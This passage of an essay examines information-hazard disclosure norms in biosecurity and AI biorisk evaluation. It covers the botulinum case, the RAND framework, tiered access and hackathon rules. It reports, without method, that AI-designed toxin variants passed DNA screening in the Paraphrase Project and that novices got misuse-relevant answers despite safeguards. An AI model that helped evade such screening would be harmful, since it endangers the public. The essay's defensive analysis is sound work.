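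Once the CDC had the bacterium, it answered the main question in less than a year. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported in December 2014 that the stockpiled antitoxin worked in mice. The toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid of two known types. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* (2015), the CDC study's lead author guessed that the Californian team had used an older, weaker antitoxin. The original alarm did have some basis, because antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they do the standard types, as the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* points out.

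The department said in its defence that it rarely made discoveries with implications for national security and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarises, Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, praised the researchers for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought that other laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner, perhaps before publication, and the sequence in confidence. Lewis and colleagues also have doubts about the secrecy, partly because the worst case was a new terror weapon and not a global catastrophe.

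The case is stronger evidence against withholding information from defenders than against withholding it from the public. Under Lewis's own advice, Arnon should have sent the bacterium to the CDC when it first asked. The case is also not an example of a newcomer deferring to a consensus, since Arnon was a senior specialist who held out against nearly everyone he consulted. It does show how much one person's veto can put at risk. The antitoxin happened to work, but if it had failed, the government would have lost more than two years it could have used to develop a better one.

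Expert 5 describes how the problem currently affects companies that make DNA to order. They have to decide whether a customer's request is dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. Expert 5 calls this "probably the number one argument against information hazards", because the companies may be unable to recognise the dangerous orders they are responsible for stopping.

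### How much published information helps an attacker

The case for secrecy depends on information being a large part of what an attacker lacks. Expert 5 doubts that it is. Virologists need decades of training to learn to work with one family of viruses, and Expert 5 thinks that exciting stories about weapons built in a garage inspire attackers more than a realistic account of the expense, obstacles and likelihood of getting caught would. Expert 9 adds that anyone skilled enough to use a dangerous idea can probably find it in the scientific literature, while anyone without the skill will struggle to use it.

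*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, supports this with evidence about tacit knowledge, or bench skill, from the history of weapons programmes. The staff of one Soviet weapons plant received detailed written instructions and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work beside them, and they then had to adapt the process to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of the necessary knowledge belongs to a whole team and disappears when the team breaks up. Covert groups find it especially hard to build up this knowledge because hiding from the authorities interferes with learning.

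Crawford and colleagues cite her earlier book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, when they warn that publishing technical details could remove an obstacle for terrorists. But she concludes that written details don't remove much of that obstacle, and that governments should concentrate on making expertise harder to acquire through export controls and inspections.

Defenders of secrecy can accept all of this history and still want to withhold information. Knowing what to attempt is a separate barrier from skill, and it matters most for people who already have the skill. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Richard Moulange argues that AI is also eroding the skill barrier. On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, AI models scored 45%, while expert virologists scored 22% in their own specialities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that written advice is still not bench skill, and that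 a beginner can't spot the errors in it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes limited evidence and continuing disagreement among informed people. Lewis's case for withholding ideas that weaker groups might one day be able to use grows stronger as the skill barrier becomes less certain.

Some of the information is already public, though nobody knows how much of it matters. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the biology preprint site. A keyword search reduced these to 2,361. An AI model then scored the 1,000 most recent for signs of dual-use content and flagged 232. The headline rate of 23% therefore applies to papers already selected for worrying words. If the same rate held for the rest of the 2,361, the flagged papers would be about 1% of the whole collection.

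Even that figure is unreliable. Sharma and colleagues gave the model only titles and abstracts, and did not have people check its scores on a large scale. When the model scored the same papers three times, its consistency fell below the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria. A second model gave the selected papers average scores about one-sixth as high. Sharma and colleagues also say that their method doesn't measure whether a paper would help anyone cause harm. The study therefore can't establish that one more publication would add little. They draw a more cautious conclusion from it, and recommend screening papers and restricting access to high-risk methods while keeping summaries open.

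### Proposed remedies

Bakerlee and Alexanian respond to the complaint that their norms are awful for shared understanding by writing, "Agreed, it's awful". They accept that caution limits coordination and new ideas and makes it harder for newcomers to work out what is going on. They still think caution is the best default for beginners, and expect that even the ideal balance would be frustrating. In a comment on the 2023 post, Alexanian says that some people would disagree with the guidance because they want stricter, more explicit rules, others because they think that warning people about hazards draws attention to them, and others because they think the guidance encourages too much deference.

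The 2023 post asks for "more nuance", not less caution. Two of its three suggested remedies are a manual and an advice line. The manual would explain what is hazardous, so that people don't avoid harmless subjects out of fear. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance is a start, but they wrote it for reading groups, and the post also asks for advice on blog posts, shared documents and conversations with chatbots. The advice line would be a trusted person newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something is hazardous. The contacts in the guidance already do part of this job.

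A manual and an advice line would give newcomers clearer answers, but they would still be taking someone else's word for them. The third proposal, a restricted online forum, would let members see and challenge each other's reasoning, but somebody would have to decide whom to admit, and a leak could expose many hazards at once. Outsiders such as Thorstad would still have to take the members' conclusions on trust.

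Keim's proposals for sensitive scientific data would address more of that problem. He suggests having a third party with no stake in the research control access, so that scientists can't use security as an excuse to shut out competitors. Alternatively, the data could come with a "sunset clause", a date by which its owners must release it. A deadline would suit the botulinum sequence, which became much less sensitive once the antitoxin had proved effective. It would work less well for a general idea for a new weapon, because defenders may never be ready for it.

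## How the advice has been applied to research on AI misuse

Lewis's profile doesn't apply its norm to AI, but the guidance for newcomers does so briefly, in an answer to a common question about the many groups that red-team AI models by testing whether they would help someone misuse biology. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage newcomers from red teaming biology, even in small and trusted groups, but they judged that the published AI work they knew of in March 2024 had been "fairly responsible" in handling information hazards.

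Bakerlee and Alexanian give two reasons. The first is that AI red teaming can lead to a fix, because a developer may change its model in response to the results, or policymakers may see them while deciding on rules. The second is that the researchers had tested whether AI makes known routes to harm easier and had not looked for new ones. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that these studies take place in a very different setting from a reading group, so their answer is not an invitation for beginners to try the same thing.

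AI tests now cover more than known routes. Anthropic assesses its models for two levels of danger. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In a June 2026 system card, the public safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

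Such tests need not produce new hazards. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, the most recent automated test Anthropic had introduced for CB-2 was an exercise in designing RNA sequences. A developer can measure that kind of design skill without asking for a weapon. But the published verdicts now touch on models' ability to come up with new weapons, a subject that Bakerlee and Alexanian marked as possibly hazardous. When a developer announces that a model is close to that threshold, a capable attacker also learns which model to try.

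Some AI researchers use "infohazard" differently, to mean a discovery that would speed up the development of AI itself. The guidance's reading list includes a policy by the AI company Conjecture that is mainly about such discoveries. The policy is meant to keep ideas from other developers who would build on them, whereas Lewis wants to keep ideas from people who intend harm.

### Who can fix the flaw

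Bakerlee and Alexanian's point about fixes also explains why computer security and biosecurity have different customs for disclosing weaknesses. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually gives the maker time to fix it, often about 90 days, then publishes a detailed account so that others can learn to find similar flaws. This works because the maker can issue a patch, other programmers can avoid the mistake, and users can protect themselves cheaply. A biological weakness has no maker to notify, a specific countermeasure can take years, and a general one may be very expensive or impossible. The custom that suits AI research depends on what the researcher has found.

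If the flaw is in a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix it for every user at once, so it makes sense to report the flaw privately and publish later. The fix can still make the model less useful. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes many biology questions to an older and weaker model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of questions "sometimes comically" broad. A fix may also do little to prevent misuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which beginners had access to several leading models from 2025, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards.

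Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer can improve the next version but can't recall the copies, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) says that the decision to release one is often irreversible. Red teaming is therefore most useful before release. Publishing a flaw afterwards may warn governments and other developers, but it also helps anyone who already has a copy.

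Developers can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The company EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the data for its protein model ESM3. At a National Academies workshop on how to share computer-based biology, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that this made the model less useful to people studying viruses or developing vaccines (*Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Another speaker, Lynda Stuart, doubted that withholding data would stop a determined attacker, who could retrain a released model on other data.

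The danger may also lie in the biology rather than the model. If a tester gets a model to suggest a workable new way to cause harm, the developer can stop the model from repeating it, but the method would still work, and another model or person could arrive at it. Only a biological or public-health measure would remove the danger. Lewis's advice then applies just as it would if a person had thought of the idea.

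### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project had features of both fields, since an AI tool revealed a biological danger that a fairly small number of companies could address. In 2023 the Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann used AI design tools to generate altered versions of a known toxin on a computer, as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that they sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order, and that virtually all of the sequences passed the companies' safety screening. At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

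They worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the screening software, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the patches. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that they took this approach from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until a patch is ready. The project therefore matched Lewis's preference for targeted disclosure, but its stated model was computer security. It is linked to the biosecurity guidance through Alexanian, whom Microsoft lists among the project's 12 contributors.

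Deciding what to publish was harder than deciding when. Horvitz's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that people could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the project, described how a paper on it was reviewed. The workshop proceedings identify that paper as a 2024 report by Wittmann and colleagues. Diggans said each reviewer's opinion depended on their tolerance for risk. The most risk-averse reviewers could have an outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

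Consultation among professionals can therefore turn into a set of vetoes, much as it can for a newcomer who gives up at the first "no". The reviewers also had few facts to settle their disagreements. Diggans pointed out that nobody could make the altered toxins to see whether they would be good weapons. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues safely gathered some of the missing evidence by studying harmless proteins as stand-ins in the laboratory.

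Sofroniew had a different experience with the experts who reviewed EvolutionaryScale's model. The company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones, and they agreed with each other fairly easily. But Lewis worries most about rare and extreme events, which this approach can exclude as hypothetical. Reviewers may agree because leaving those events out makes the question easier.

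The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the Paraphrase paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he was trying to prevent bad actors from reproducing it. The solution was tiered access, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and code in several tiers according to how hazardous they are. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently.

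*Science* accepted this plan, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. The plan resembles Keim's proposal after the botulinum case, but IBBIS is not fully independent of the project, because Alexanian was working there when she contributed to it. The plan also allows for releasing the material when the risk subsides, but unlike Keim's proposal, it sets no fixed date. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) extends the idea from data to the tools themselves, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. Arranging such a system for every sensitive paper would take a lot of time and money. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, told the National Academies workshop that journals still lacked "a good general solution".

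### RAND's disclosure framework

Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and more formal rules for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, has drafted rules for its own work, which includes studies of AI in biology. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out these rules, under which researchers assess each project more than once. They submit a ten-question form with the proposal, which takes them under half an hour to fill in. If the centre approves the project, they fill in a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. They repeat both forms at the end, before publishing, in case the project has produced an unexpected hazard.

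The researchers score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 5. The two scores give a position on a five-by-five grid, which places the project in a risk group. The working paper's summary lists four categories of risk, and a later passage lists three. Both counts have a basis in the final scheme, because there are four groups but the top two share a label:

| Risk group | Label | What the centre should do |
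|---|---|---|
| Low | No disclosure risks | Proceed with no special action |
| Intermediate | Some disclosure risks | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major disclosure risks | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major disclosure risks | Do not do the research |

The four groups matter more than the three labels because "major" covers both research the centre may do in private and research it should not do at all. Lewis also left open whether red teaming should be done in private or not at all.

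Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is least reliable for unlikely but severe events, because probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same row. For an event at Lewis's threshold of about 800 million deaths, the expected toll is 80,000 at 0.01% and 8 million at 1%. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for such events, which are the ones Lewis cares about most.

The framework provides for an "independent review entity", but its independence is limited. The centre's leaders convene it when they think a case is difficult, its members include RAND staff as well as outsiders, and it only gives advice. The process also depends on researchers noticing a hazard, because someone who sees none answers "no" to the opening question and skips the rest of the form. Still, researchers have to write down their reasons, and Atanda and colleagues suggest publishing anonymised case summaries.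 A newcomer who defers to Lewis's community consensus gets neither written reasons nor case summaries.

### What AI evaluations publish and withhold

AI developers usually publish a model's scores on biological tests and a judgment of the risk, but keep most of the questions and answers private. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on expert red teaming of Claude Mythos Preview, trials of how much the model helped people, and automated tests. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the model's system card, gives the result of one trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using the new model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model. Readers can see from these averages that the new model helped people more than the earlier one, without learning how to write a protocol.

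Zhang and colleagues, at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, made a similar division in their paper, which reports the study's design, test formats and overall results but not the operational detail. They gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The paper is mostly safe by the standards of the biosecurity guidance, since Bakerlee and Alexanian allow discussion of what users can learn from language models about well-known agents.

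The law also limits what researchers can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a study of AI assistance with weapons could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test models on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified. The report says this lack of evidence adds to already substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the risk.

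However, information hazards can't explain everything developers leave out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues had drawn up. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The first two might help an attacker, but saying in advance what result would count as dangerous would not.

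Reed and colleagues' case studies show why the details of a test matter. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, using a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which made the test, ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Outsiders could discover this improvement because OpenAI had named the test and its format. They can't make a similar comparison using the 33-question test of weapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, because that test is private. Reed and colleagues say readers can't tell whether it tests recall or planning, and suggest that companies publish one example with any dangerous parts removed.

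Several developers already share many of the missing details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. To make this visible to the public, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that when a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer show it to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. This combines targeted disclosure with a public record that somebody checked the detail. Readers still have to trust the third party, but unlike the colleagues who turned Thorstad away, it would have made a specific claim under its own name.

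Other researchers want to limit AI companies' discretion to withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a company that promised to publish its evaluations while taking care to limit information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. The reviewers ask for criteria set in advance. Without them, readers can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar limit proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A developer could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material from an outside assessment, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

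Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, fears that an exception for information hazards could become an excuse for selective secrecy. He proposes that whoever withholds something should sign a statement of the reasons, enter it in a public log and set a date to reconsider the decision. In his pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and he coded it alone. It also covers alignment research in general, so secrecy about biology can't be the main reason the checks were missing.

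Safeguards can prevent outside checks even when a company publishes a great deal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, so outsiders need the company's approval to test more thoroughly.

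### Rules for newcomers

The original advice was for beginners, and the clearest example of its use in AI is also a set of rules for beginners. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact, which gives Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance to its students, ran a three-day hackathon on AI and biosecurity with Apart Research and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. BlueDot Impact advertised it with the words "No biosecurity experience required". The hackathon drew more than 550 sign-ups and 85 submissions, according to CyberBio26 (2026), a workshop where the organisers presented the results.

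*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions taken at the hackathon. Reviewers checked submissions for information hazards before release, and the organisers restricted any code or data that might make misuse easier. The organisers also included a session on responsible disclosure and ruled out proposed topics that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. Participants could build and compare tools for screening DNA orders, but the organisers did not invite them to search for ways to defeat protections. This follows the distinction Lewis made in 2020 between red teaming and work that favours the defender.

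The forum post *Ideas for AI x bio hackathon projects* lists useful things for participants to build. Its author works at IBBIS and took part in the Paraphrase Project, and Alexanian is the only listed contributor to that project who fits this description. The post warns that a weekend spent designing ways to disguise dangerous sequences could create more risk than it removed. It asks anyone who does so anyway to disclose the method privately first, so that the main screening tools can catch the results. Its author had already received some red-teaming reports of little use, because nobody could tell whether the disguised sequences would work. That is one specialist's experience, but it fits Lewis's expectation that outsiders' red teaming would bring less benefit and more risk. The post also suggests defensive work, such as better ways to verify customers and keep records on DNA-making machines,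 which is close to the self-contained projects that Lewis hoped to offer outsiders.
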